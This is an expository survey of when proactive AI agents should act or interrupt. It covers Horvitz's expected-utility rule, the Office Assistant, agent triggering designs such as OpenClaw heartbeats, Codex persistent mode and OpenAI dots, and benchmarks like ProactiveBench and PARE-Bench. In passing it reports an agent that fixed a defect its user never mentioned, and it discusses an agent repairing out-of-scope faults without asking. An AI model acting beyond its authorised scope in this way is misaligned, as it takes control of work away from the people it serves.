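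Before building the models, the team tested how well people could do the same job. Excel experts sat in a separate room, watched users' screens and typed advice, while the users believed it came from an experimental program. The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they were typically unsure. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded they had guessed right, and sent more of the same advice. With practice they became more cautious and started using conditional wording, such as "if you are trying to do x".

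In January 1997 Microsoft released Office '97 with the Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip. The 1998 paper calls Lumière's prototypes the basis for the Assistant, while Microsoft's current web page for *The Lumiere Project* uses the more careful phrase "components of the Office Assistant". One component was the Bayesian analysis of typed questions, which had already appeared in Office '95 as the Answer Wizard. The Assistant also used information about the current document and the user's latest actions, and it covered thousands of possible goals.

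Microsoft left much else out of the Assistant, which kept no lasting profile of the user, did not estimate their skill, and considered only a few recent actions. Most importantly here, Microsoft did not use probability or expected utility to choose when to offer unrequested help. Users saw the results of the Bayesian inference only when they asked for assistance. According to Horvitz's own account, *Lumiere Project*, a relatively simple set of rules triggered the unrequested tips, which the researchers had worried would be distracting.

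Horvitz has an obvious reason to distance his method from a widely disliked product, but he and his colleagues had already listed the missing parts in 1998. The paperclip's failure is evidence against interrupting people based on simple rules, but it doesn't show whether the expected-utility rule would have done better, because the Assistant never used it.

### Preparing early and presenting later

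The agent that worked overnight to prepare materials for a human evaluation did not interrupt its user until morning, when it suggested them. Oh and colleagues point out that work too minor to justify an immediate interruption may therefore still be worth preparing with spare computing power. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of wearable assistants, also separates preparing an answer from deciding whether to interrupt with it. This separation works only if the preparation has no effects outside the agent's own workspace. Reading the budget and drafting a note meet this condition, but sending the note does not.

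Horvitz had worked on preparing for future requests since at least 1997, when *Models of Continual Computation* described using the idle time between problems to solve likely future ones. His 2001 paper addresses how to divide that time to minimize the user's expected wait for the next answer. Each minute spent preparing for a request shortens the expected wait by one minute times the probability that the request will come. The computer should therefore finish preparing for the most likely request before moving to the next most likely, regardless of how long each one takes.

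Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the office manager will ask in the morning for a summary of all contracts, which takes ten minutes to produce, and a 0.3 chance that he will instead ask for a comparison of renewal dates with the budget, which takes two. If the agent has ten idle minutes beforehand, spending them all on the summary shortens his expected wait by five minutes. Doing the comparison first and then eight minutes of the summary shortens it by 4.6. The best order also depends on how much each delay matters. Suppose a minute of waiting for the comparison matters twice as much to him as a minute of waiting for the summary. Each minute of work on the comparison is then worth 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the summary, so the agent should do the comparison first.

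To minimize waiting, the computer only has to rank requests by likelihood. Choosing whether to send a note unasked also requires the probabilities themselves, and an agent can rank the manager's wishes correctly but be unable to estimate whether the top one has a probability of 0.6 or 0.96. A mistake in preparation also tends to do less harm, since it wastes some computing and leaves the manager waiting as long as he would have anyway.

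Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *Sleep-time Compute*. They split mathematics problems into background information and a question. The model first read only the background and wrote down inferences that might be useful, then received the question. It needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy as without the preparation. The benefit was largest when the question was easy to predict from the background. When the model could use plenty of computation after the question arrived, the preparation could slightly reduce accuracy on the school-level problems, perhaps because the notes contained irrelevant material.

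Horvitz's simplest results treat idle time as free, which is no longer realistic for someone who pays for every word a model produces. Lin and colleagues counted this cost and found that preparing in advance cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared the same background. That figure assumes that output produced while the user waits costs ten times as much as output produced in advance. Preparation was less cost-effective with only one question per background. These experiments are evidence about when an agent should compute, but none involved interrupting anyone, so they don't show when it should speak.

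### Two literatures and a missing outcome

In the survey *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An argues that the interruption research of 1999 to 2017 and the agent research of 2024 to 2026 have developed almost without citing each other. According to An, recent researchers have separately rediscovered parts of the cost of interruption. Some penalize false alarms, while others consider mental load, breaches of social norms or computing expense, and no work combines these factors.

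*Sleep-time Compute* cites nothing by Horvitz, but other recent papers draw on his work. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which concerns agents in group chats, traces its question to his 1999 paper. Oh and colleagues use both his rule and his work on idle time. Bui and Evangelopoulos base their top level of proactivity on the rule. They also compared five deployed coding agents and found none whose public documentation describes a meaningful calculation of interruption cost, so products are further removed from Horvitz's work than papers are.

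An sees a deeper obstacle in the lack of an accepted measure of success for general assistance. In principle, an agent could learn when to intervene by trial and error (reinforcement learning), but it would need a score after each attempt.

Mobile health researchers define decision points, moments at which an app could send a prompt, and randomize what the app does at each one. They then score the result by a short-term outcome that they have good reason to link to the patient's health. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) uses data from a trial that encouraged people to brush their teeth, in which the system randomly chose whether to send a prompt at each decision point. Because the choice was random, the prompted and unprompted occasions should be alike on average in everything else, such as how busy or tired people were, so a difference in brushing can be attributed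 to the prompt.

Even there, good timing was hard. The system sent prompts at fixed times, based on when users had expected to brush. Of 3,319 periods with a prompt, 1,808 also included brushing, and some of those prompts came after the person had already brushed. When brushing followed the prompt, the average gap was 2.2 hours. The designers could see this problem because they could record when brushing happened. But the trial randomized whether to send a prompt, not the time of day, so it can't directly show which time would have worked best.

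A company could randomize an office assistant's notes just as easily, by holding back half of them, but it would be harder to decide what to measure afterward. The manager's clicks are available at once, but they show only what he accepted. A surprise charge matters more, but it may not appear for weeks, and most notes will never prevent one. One proposed benchmark includes an explicit penalty for interrupting. Tests of its scoring on 131.5 hours of labeled material showed that the scores can distinguish between policies, but not that a better score means users are better off.

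### Where the numbers come from

The rule's probabilities and utilities have to come from elsewhere. The probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that the user wants the act in nine out of ten of the cases to which the agent assigns 0.9. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the manager wants a note at 0.96 when the true figure is 0.8. It sends the note, which gains him nothing on average, when asking would have gained him three minutes. Underestimating is less harmful in this example. If the agent estimates 0.9 when the true figure is 0.99, it asks needlessly and he loses less than a minute.

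LookOut's training data illustrate how such errors can arise. Half of its example messages called for the calendar, but in a real mailbox the proportion might be one in ten. If a classifier calibrated for the even mixture gives a message a 0.9 probability of needing the calendar, the same evidence in that mailbox should give a probability of only 0.5. Developers can correct for this if they know the true proportion, and LookOut could also keep learning from its user's mail. A general agent that looks for any kind of need has no obvious equivalent of that proportion.

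Calibration is hardest to check for the decisions where it matters most, such as the contract cancellation. The threshold there was 0.995, or one mistake in 200. To be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is no higher than that, a tester would need about 600 comparable cases with no mistakes. No office manager cancels that many contracts, so the evidence would have to come from other people, whose wishes may differ from his.

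Another risk is calibrating the wrong probability. *PRISM* (2026) applies the 1999 rule to language-model agents. Its agent intervenes only when the calibrated probability that the user will accept help exceeds a threshold derived from the harm of missed help and false alarms. The system also estimates separately whether the user needs help, which is sensible because users in the Lumière study readily followed advice that led them astray. An agent that learned only from acceptance could have predicted those users' behavior perfectly while continuing to give them advice that wasted their time.

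The utilities are no easier to obtain. Researchers have measured some of the time that people lose to interruptions, but a user also has to weigh that time against annoyance and goodwill. LookOut let users set a threshold directly instead of stating utilities, although Horvitz notes that any threshold implies a set of utilities. If an agent can only act or stay silent, a threshold of 0.9 implies that an unwanted act is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good, and few users who set it would realize they had made this judgment.

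Someone also has to choose whose utilities count. So far the example has counted only the office manager's time. Suppose the note would save the budget holder an hour of rearranging payments, whether or not the office manager wanted her to have it. If the agent weighs her time equally with his, it should send the note without asking, even when it is certain he would object.

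## How deployed agents are triggered: documentation and code

Companies that sell agents publish a good deal about what can trigger a run, what text the model then receives, and what it may do without approval. Their manuals and public code are good evidence of design, but only records of real runs would show how often a model follows its instructions, such as one to stay silent when nothing has changed.

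### From an event to a run

Anthropic's guide for developers describes an always-on agent with five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Within these parts, the model runs the same tool loop as in any other agent. The supplier's email about the earlier renewal date can pass through all five.

The simplest design has no inbox, and the mail service's automatic notice of each new email starts the agent directly. Anthropic warns that two events arriving together can start competing runs. For example, the supplier might send the renewal notice and, a second later, a correction that moves the date to November 15. Neither run has any record of the other, so the calendar ends up with the date from whichever run writes last. A crash can also lose an event. If the agent's server fails just as the notice arrives, nothing records that the email needed attention, and the budget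 holder learns of the change only when the charge appears.

With an inbox, the notice goes to a handler, a small web service that writes the event to a durable list (the inbox), usually a database table. A worker, a separate background program, reads the list and starts the run. If the worker crashes, the event is still on the list when the worker restarts. The inbox records each event's status, so the worker can find unfinished events. The inbox can also discard duplicates when a service sends the same notice twice. To prevent competing runs, the worker must also process related events one at a time.

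If the worker crashes after sending a note to the budget holder but before marking the event as finished, it may still send the note again when it restarts. If the supplier sends a reminder a week later, that is a new event rather than a duplicate, so the agent needs a memory of the first email to detect that the matter is already being handled.

When the worker picks up the supplier's email, it starts a run inside a session, the transcript of messages and tool calls. The model drafts the note to the budget holder, the run saves its record, and the agent goes idle again. An idle agent uses no tokens, the units of text that developers pay for when they use a model.

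Anything the agent needs later has to survive that sleep. *Long-running agents*, by Cloudflare, a company that hosts such agents, calls them "durable identities, not always-on processes". On Cloudflare's service, databases, schedules and saved checkpoints survive when the agent's program stops, but ordinary variables and timers held in working memory do not. A developer who writes a three-day reminder as an ordinary timer will lose it when Cloudflare unloads the program. A reliable timer is a stored record of a due time that puts another event in the inbox at that time. If the office manager has not answered a question about the draft by Thursday, a timer can wake the agent to ask again.

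On Thursday, the agent also has to take account of its Monday run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a session that lasts for weeks will exceed it. Many harnesses then shorten older messages, and the agent can recover a lost detail only if the harness has stored it elsewhere. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps the session log outside the context window and lets the agent fetch parts of it, such as the few events before a particular moment. Without a similar way to retrieve earlier messages, the agent could lose the office manager's remark that he was still negotiating, and again press him to warn the budget holder.

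Permissions determine which steps need a person's approval. By default, OpenAI's workspace agents, which belong to a team instead of one user, ask for approval before any "write action", which sends, edits, posts or deletes something in a connected application. The agent's builder can turn these approvals off or set them separately for particular actions. Builders can also limit which actions the agent may request from an application, but these limits do not filter what the application returns, so an agent allowed to search still receives the full results. Other permissions cover the use of passwords. According to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026), Anthropic introduced scheduled runs for Managed Agents in June 2026, along with storage for API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, so that an agent can use a key without seeing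 it in plain text.

The outbox carries results and questions to the user, who is probably not watching. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built an application around the outbox alone. *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* describes an agent that works in the background and comes back to the user when it has finished or is stuck, "and not before". The renewal agent is stuck because it has a draft but no permission to send it. It can leave its question in the outbox and end the run. The office manager's "yes" at nine the next morning is a new event that starts a second run, which sends the note. A single piece of work may therefore have more than one mode of invocation, since an outside event triggered the first run and a user's message triggered the second.

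### OpenClaw's heartbeat

Unlike an arriving email, a heartbeat wakes the agent whether or not anything has happened, so most of OpenClaw's heartbeat settings are for avoiding wasted runs and unwanted messages.

When the 30-minute timer fires, the harness skips the run without calling the model if the time is outside any active hours the user has set or if the agent is busy with other work. It also checks the user's checklist, a text file called HEARTBEAT.md, which can give each task its own interval. For example, the agent could look for urgent email every 30 minutes and for meetings that need preparation every two hours. The harness puts only the tasks that are due into the prompt, and skips the run if none are due.

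If the checklist file exists but holds only blank lines, headings or comments, the harness skips the run to save money. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* contains only comments, including advice to leave the file that way to avoid the calls. If the file is missing, however, the run goes ahead and the model chooses what to do, so a user who deletes the checklist to turn heartbeats off instead gives the agent more initiative.

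A model that finds nothing worth raising replies with the fixed acknowledgement. The harness looks for it at the start or end of the reply, removes it, and discards the rest if no more than 300 characters remain. This allows for a model that adds a polite sentence, but it could also discard a real warning. For example, "The supplier has moved the renewal to November 1, and the budget still has it in December" is well under 300 characters, so the office manager would never see it if the model attached the acknowledgement by mistake. OpenClaw tells the model to leave the acknowledgement out of alerts. It also offers a tool with an explicit yes-or-no field for notifying the user, and that field overrides the text. The manual can't show how often models make the mistake.

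By default, a heartbeat has no outside destination, so the agent runs but doesn't send even a proper alert to WhatsApp, Telegram or any other messaging service until the user chooses one. The web chat history also hides heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgements, so a user reading it could easily conclude that the agent had been idle. The underlying transcript can still keep these messages.

Those quiet runs can be expensive. Each heartbeat is a full agent turn, which by default includes the history of the main conversation. By OpenClaw's estimate, this takes about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 if each heartbeat starts in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens against 96,000 to 240,000. But an agent in a fresh session has no record of the conversation in which the office manager mentioned his negotiations. In Nous Research's Hermes, users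 face the same choice between two separate features, cron jobs, which start a fresh session each time, and heartbeats, which don't. OpenClaw users can also save money by assigning heartbeats a cheaper model, but that model can stay in place for the user's next ordinary message and degrade the answer.

The default instructions have changed too. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), in January 2026 they told the agent to read the checklist, "consider outstanding tasks" and check up on its human from time to time during the day. The later default drops the last two instructions and tells the agent to follow the checklist strictly. OpenClaw lowered the agent's initiative by rewriting a few sentences, without changing the timer. The checklist is just as easy to rewrite, and the agent can do it if the user asks, which also makes the file useful to an attacker.

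OpenClaw's manual is partly out of date. The page that prints the new, strict default prompt also describes it as "intentionally broad" and quotes two instructions that have since been removed. From that explanation, a reader would expect the agent to look for work, but the printed prompt tells it to keep to its list. The printed prompt is the better guide because the harness sends it to the model word for word.

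### Who sets the timer and who chooses the task

*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, an essay on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, sorts background agents by who decides when the next run happens and who decides what to do in it. With Codex Automations or Claude Code's "loop" command, the user decides both. With the "goal" command in either product, the agent keeps working at its own pace until it meets a stopping condition set by the user. The essay lists only one system in which the model controls both the timing and the tasks, an unreleased mode of Codex. It lists none in which a person or company sets the timer and the model decides what to do. OpenClaw's heartbeat fits that category when the checklist is missing, and ChatGPT Pulse did too.

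OpenAI launched Pulse in September 2025. It prepared a personal briefing for each user every morning and, with the user's permission, could read Gmail and Google Calendar in the background. According to the same essay, OpenAI retired it on June 17, 2026. The essay attributes this to three faults: Pulse padded its briefings with matters that users had settled weeks earlier, it misjudged when to contact users, and it gave them something to read every day instead of getting anything done. The essay offers no usage figures, so this explanation is best taken as informed opinion. It is more telling that OpenAI moved the useful parts of Pulse into scheduled tasks and web monitoring that users set up themselves, which returned the choice of topic from the model to the user.

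Those tasks can now start in response to events as well as at set times. According to OpenAI's help pages, a task in ChatGPT Work, the company's product for longer assignments, can start when a Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a Slack channel, or when there is activity on a pull request (a proposed code change on GitHub). Ordinary conversations can also receive events. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to follow a Slack channel, whose new messages then enter the conversation as they appear. The user still has to describe what to watch for and what to do about it, so the office manager could use such a task to copy renewal dates into a calendar only if he thought of it first.

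OpenAI's dots also look for work. Reynar distinguishes OpenAI's products by what each one monitors: a dot covers the applications its owner has connected, a workspace agent covers the sources its builder chose, and a scheduled task covers only what a user told it to check. When its owner is not using it, a dot uses read-only tools to search the connected applications for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, adds that dots can run scheduled checks between conversations. The read-only limit applies Horvitz's separation of preparing from presenting, since a dot that misjudges what its owner wants during this research changes nothing in the owner's accounts.

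An agent may need its user's approval before it acts on what it finds. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication and waited for his approval before sending the invoice. Users can choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

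OpenAI picked these examples to sell the product, and the launch material includes no count of suggestions that owners found useless to compare with successes like the television refund. *Introducing dots* presents agents "built to handle everything", while the help page advises new users to start with a project and give the dot a goal, which is closer to ordinary delegation. Since November 18, 2026, dots have been available by default in eligible company and university workspaces unless an administrator opts out, so some people will have access to one without having looked for it.

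Coding products mostly let the user choose the task. Bui and Evangelopoulos place three of them on their middle, scheduled level: Claude Code's routines, the Automations feature of the code editor Cursor, and the scheduled tasks of Google's coding agent Jules.

| Product | What starts a run | Who chooses the task | What it may do unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse (September 2025 to June 2026) | A daily schedule | The model | Prepare a briefing |
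| ChatGPT Work tasks | A schedule, an event or a change it monitors | The user | Carry out the saved task with connected applications |
| OpenAI workspace agents | A schedule or a request in Slack | The builder | Read; changes need approval unless the builder switches this off |
| OpenAI dots | The owner's message, a scheduled check or the dot's own review | The owner sets goals; the dot also finds work | Read connected applications; further actions depend on the owner's settings |
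| Claude Code routines | A schedule, a call from another program or a GitHub event | The user, in a saved prompt | Carry out the saved coding task |
| Cursor Automations | A schedule or a predefined event | The user | Carry out the specified coding task |
| Jules scheduled tasks | A schedule | The user | Carry out the specified coding task |
| OpenClaw heartbeat | A recurring timer | The user's checklist, or the model if the file is missing | Run a full agent turn |

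ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) lists Google's Gemini Spark and Meta's Muse among nine agents that start from a schedule or another trigger, have their own computing resources and work inside the user's accounts. Some of the nine can spend money. ClawBeat describes these features for the group as a whole, so the article supports counting Spark and Muse among agents that start without a prompt, but it doesn't specify who chooses their tasks or which of their actions need approval.

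### The persistent mode in Codex's code

OpenAI publishes the code for the command-line version of Codex, so outsiders can sometimes see a feature before its release. On August 27, 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that the code contained an unfinished "persistent mode". *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, an article for developers, lists three components that WIRED found. The first is a new option in the menu where users set how much computing the model uses for reasoning. The second, called "Proactivity", instructs the agent to create follow-up tasks for itself without waiting for the user. The third is a tool for messaging the user without being asked, with an instruction to do so "sparingly".

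*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* goes through the instructions in the agent's code. When the system "samples" the model again (runs it again) without a new request from the user, the agent should look for useful follow-up work. Before each sleep, it records its goal, the current status, what would count as finished, and when to check next. It checks every one to three minutes while a task is active and less often when progress is slow. These instructions are more modest than news coverage suggested. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, for example, described "24/7 bot operation" and an "endless operation model".

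The headlines did have some basis. The menu entry reads "Continue working until put to sleep", and a task that stayed active around the clock would wake the agent between 480 and 1,440 times a day, 10 to 30 times as often as OpenClaw's default heartbeat. In what the user experiences and pays, that is close to always on. Costs would be especially hard to predict for monitoring because, under its instructions, the agent may not end a monitoring task on its own.

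The gap between description and code is largest for "proactivity." Gizmodo explains it as the agent creating its own follow-up tasks, and sensibly adds that its usefulness depends on how well the agent predicts what should come next. It leaves out the accompanying limit, which is that the agent must ask before changing anything outside what the user has authorized ("Persistence does not broaden that scope"). Codex's existing approval settings also still apply.

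The essay illustrates this with a programmer who asks Codex to fix an unreliable test. The agent makes the fix, wakes two minutes later to see whether the project's automated checks have passed, finds them still running, and goes back to sleep. When it wakes again later, it finds a failure, reads the logs, traces the problem to the network and waits. Once the checks pass, it tells the programmer and asks whether to fix two similar faults in the same file.

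This run is hypothetical. The essay's writer worked it out from the instructions, and a real model might not behave so well. Under the instructions, the agent must both look for useful follow-up work and stay within the scope of the request, and two similar faults in the same file could reasonably be considered in or out of scope. An agent that repaired them without asking would be acting like Oh and colleagues' agent, which fixed a defect its user had not mentioned.

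Other instructions deal with unwanted messages. The agent should not repeat what it has already told the user, and a timed wake-up is not in itself a reason to message the user. If another program can announce that a job has finished, the agent should rely on that announcement instead of checking repeatedly.

Persistent mode had not shipped when these accounts appeared. Codex's requests to OpenAI's servers marked the option as disabled, and a company spokesperson said OpenAI was testing the feature but had "no immediate plans to launch it". The dots that OpenAI launched a month later are a separate product, so their release does not mean Codex users received the mode.

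### What coding agents document about interrupting

Bui and Evangelopoulos went through public documentation and press reports on five deployed coding agents: Cursor's Background Agents and its Automations, GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Jules, and Claude Code's routines. They checked each against five criteria:

1. The agent observes what the developer is doing and works out the cost of interrupting before it shows a message.
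2. It treats silence as an explicit choice, so that it can have something to say and decide against saying it.
3. It records how each developer responds and changes its later decisions accordingly.
4. It takes in events from at least three of five areas: code, project management, communication, infrastructure and the developer's own behavior.
5. It can reach the developer without her having to open a separate tool.

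All five products met the last criterion, and none met either of the first two. Only Cursor Automations clearly drew on three or more areas. It also earned partial credit for learning because it has a memory, but its documentation doesn't make clear whether the memory affects what developers see. The makers evidently focused on what an agent can react to and how it can reach people, and had published nothing about whether a given message is worth the interruption.

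The missing calculation can be simple. Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from signals such as how long the developer has been idle, how fast she is typing, whether she is handling an incident, what is on her calendar, and whether she has just dismissed other messages. OpenClaw's active hours are a cruder version of this. They can stop a heartbeat at three in the morning, but in the afternoon they don't account for whether the user is concentrating on a report or free.

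OpenClaw's acknowledgement and Codex's unreleased instructions, neither of which was in the comparison, come closer to the second criterion because they give the model an explicit way to stay quiet. Both leave the decision to the model's general judgment, without an estimate of how disruptive an interruption would be at that moment. They also lack the threshold that Horvitz's rule would use to decide when to stay silent.

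A failing mark in the comparison means that Bui and Evangelopoulos found no description of a feature, so the product may still have it. A company could, for example, tune the timing of its messages without publicizing it and still get a failing mark. But companies tend to advertise features that customers would like, so the lack of a description from all five is some evidence that the feature was absent, or at least not yet good enough to mention. The only system credited with both deliberate silence and learning from feedback was LangChain's Ambient Agents, which is a reference architecture, a plan from which developers can build agents. Its marks are also for what the plan describes, so an agent built from it could still interrupt at the wrong moment.

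## Benchmarks and simulations of unprompted help

Researchers test an agent that waits for requests by giving it a task and checking the result. An agent that acts unasked has no request to check against, so researchers first have to establish when it should have helped. There are three main ways to do this, and the supplier's email about the earlier renewal date could be used in any of them.

The researcher could record an office manager's computer activity for a week, ask people to mark the moments when help would have been welcome, and replay the recording to an agent. The activity is real, but the agent can't change what happens next. She could instead put the email and the December budget among several hundred ordinary documents and see whether the agent finds the conflict. This test has a clear right answer, but an agent that assumes every folder contains a problem will look better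 than it is. Or she could have a second language model play the office manager for several simulated days and accept or refuse the agent's offers. The agent's actions then affect what happens next, but the reactions come from a model instead of a person.

### False alarms and rare events

All three kinds of test count false alarms, where the agent gives unrequested help that the user did not want, and missed opportunities, where the user wanted help and none came. An agent can always reduce one kind of mistake by making more of the other, so neither count means much alone.

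False alarms are hard to limit because most events need no response. Suppose 200 events reach an agent in a day and 10 of them need a response. The agent acts on 90 percent of those 10 and 5 percent of the other 190. On an average day, it makes 9 right interventions and 9.5 wrong ones. If a wrong intervention does as much harm as a right one does good, the user would be slightly better off without the agent.

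| Share of unneeded events the agent acts on | Right interventions a day | Wrong interventions a day | Share of interventions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 2% | 9 | 3.8 | 70% |
| 1% | 9 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 9 | 0.95 | 90% |

On a test of 200 events with the same even mixture as LookOut's training messages, this agent would make 90 right interventions and 5 wrong ones, so about 95 percent of its interventions would be right. Researchers tend to build test sets around needs, so their scores usually overstate how often an agent's interventions would be right in practice.

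Plain accuracy is also misleading. On the ordinary day, the agent makes the right choice on 94.75 percent of events, slightly less than the 95 percent for an agent that never acts. Researchers therefore often report an F1 score, which combines the share of interventions that were right with the share of opportunities the agent caught, and is low if either is low. The agent's F1 score is 0.63 on the ordinary day and 0.92 on the evenly balanced test, while the inactive agent scores zero on both.

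### From labeled events to simulated users

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced ProactiveBench, an early benchmark for language-model agents, in *Proactive Agent*. Later researchers still use it. Lu's team collected records of real activity and used a language model to generate similar events. The benchmark contains 6,790 human-labeled events, according to Bui and Evangelopoulos. An agent reads a description of what the user is doing and either proposes a task or stays quiet. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second model, trained on people's decisions to accept or reject proposals, does the scoring, and that agents Lu's team trained for the purpose reached an F1 score of 66.47 percent.

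An agent in ProactiveBench never carries out what it proposes, so it could get credit for offering to warn the budget holder even if it couldn't have found her address.

A later experiment on the same benchmark shows that accuracy can barely change even when an agent misses far fewer opportunities. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without the researchers' own memory system. Without it, the model missed 88 percent of opportunities but was still right about 67 percent of events. With it, the model missed only 6 percent, yet its accuracy rose by barely a point, to 68 percent. The F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.74. The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of 39 percent with the memory system, which is consistent with the F1 score only if it is a share of the agent's proposals, not of the events that needed nothing.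 Calculated as a share of proposals, the false-alarm rate in the 200-event example is 51 percent rather than 5, so the rate can't be interpreted without knowing which definition a paper uses.

ProactiveBench relied partly on generated events, while ProAgentBench, released in February 2026, uses recorded work. Bui and Evangelopoulos describe it as 28,000 events from 500 hours of Microsoft 365 sessions. That is 56 events an hour, or about 450 in an eight-hour day, so 200 a day is a modest assumption. The benchmark evaluates when to help separately from how to help. To evaluate how an agent helps, it compares the agent's response with a reference, which makes scoring easy but can penalize an original idea. For example, if the user never thought to compare the renewal date with the budget, a suggestion to do so may match nothing in the record.

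*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach, in which the agent has to find a problem that nobody has mentioned. In its benchmark, PROBE, the agent searches a user's records for unspecified issues, identifies the particular bottleneck, and chooses an action that resolves it. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now more than a year old, completed all three steps in 40 percent of cases. An agent could get this score while doing fairly well on each step, because a 74 percent success rate on each of three independent steps would mean finishing only about 40 percent of cases.

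A recording also can't show how the user would have responded to the assistant's actions. For this reason, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* that only interaction can test proactive help. Their benchmark, PARE-Bench, has 143 tasks on a simulated phone, where another language model, GPT-5-mini, plays the user. The simulated user has to open apps and move from screen to screen as a person would, while the assistant can call any function directly.

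In one example, the user has a half-finished shopping list, and a roommate messages to say they are out of soap. The assistant can gather information with read-only tools, and on each turn it either waits or sends a proposal, such as adding soap to the list. If the user accepts, the assistant gets the tools it needs to make the change. The simulated user has instructions to be strict and reject vague proposals. Each of seven models ran each task four times.

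| Model | Tasks completed, average | Completed in all four runs | Completed in at least one run | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 64.3% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 60.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 57.3% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 35.0% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.8% | 58.4% |
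| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 7.7% | 17.6% |

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 42 percent is no longer a good guide to what agents can do, and the pattern of failures is more informative. Claude completed 61 percent of the tasks at least once but only 18 percent every time, and a user who has not asked for anything can't easily tell when a run has failed. The simulated user also accepted far more proposals than the assistants carried out. Qwen had nearly two thirds of its proposals accepted but completed fewer than a fifth of its tasks, so it had more trouble doing the work than recognizing what the user needed.

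Nathani and colleagues also found that a correct proposal can arrive before the user is able to judge it. The assistant receives the full text of a new email, while the user sees only a shortened notification. When the assistant immediately offered to schedule a meeting, the user sometimes ignored the offer and read the email first. This happened with 18 percent of Claude's proposals and 75 percent of Gemma's. The office manager could likewise ignore his agent if it raised the budget conflict before he knew that the supplier had written.

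Users also have unstated needs within work that they did request. *π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 tasks from five simulated professionals. Each task starts with a brief request, or occasionally a signal from the environment, that omits important requirements, such as a file-naming convention that the user established several sessions earlier. An agent gets credit for proactivity if it meets a requirement unprompted or asks a question that brings it out, but not if the user has to volunteer it.

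Scores for completing the task often differed from scores for proactivity. When DeepSeek V3.2 worked for the simulated researcher, it met 67 percent of the checklist for the finished work but uncovered only 29 percent of the unstated requirements on its own. The simulated user eventually supplied the rest. Judging only the finished documents would have hidden how much the user had to specify.

### Proactivity-Gym

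Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, the source of the example of Jordan's monitor purchase, to follow an agent for longer than a single task. Its 10 human-written scenarios each last seven to ten simulated days and contain 124 tasks in total. Some tasks arise only because of earlier actions. For example, the delivery problem occurs only if the agent placed the order. In other cases, the agent should do nothing because someone has already dealt with the matter.

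Each scenario has three versions of the user, as in Jordan's case. The team tested nine models, each in up to three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), for 23 combinations of model and harness. They ran each combination three times on every version of every scenario, or 90 runs per combination, with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

The researchers' four measures include task capability, depth agreement and judged trust. Task capability, out of 100, covers whether the agent found the unstated needs and did good work on them. Depth agreement is the percentage of tasks in which the agent went as far as that user wanted and no further. For judged trust, two language models read the history and rated the agent from one to five.

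The fourth score, for timing, comes from one moment in each scenario when two tasks compete. For example, Jordan has 20 minutes free on the phone on Tuesday morning. Reviewing the monitor purchase takes 10 minutes, and orders close at noon. Discussing the warranty takes 20 minutes, but Jordan can add it at any time in the next 30 days. The agent gets credit only if it handles the purchase now and explicitly postpones the warranty.

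| Model and harness | Task capability (0–100) | Timing | Depth agreement | Judged trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% | 3.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 56.7 | 19.4% | 50.2% | 3.86 |
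| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 7.2% | 46.6% | 3.52 |
| Gemma 4 12B, OpenClaw | 18.7 | 0% | 35.7% | 2.48 |

Averaged over its two harnesses, Claude Opus 5 had the highest task capability score, 65.1, but scored only 51.7 percent on timing and 52.4 percent on depth agreement. Every other model averaged below 20 percent on timing.

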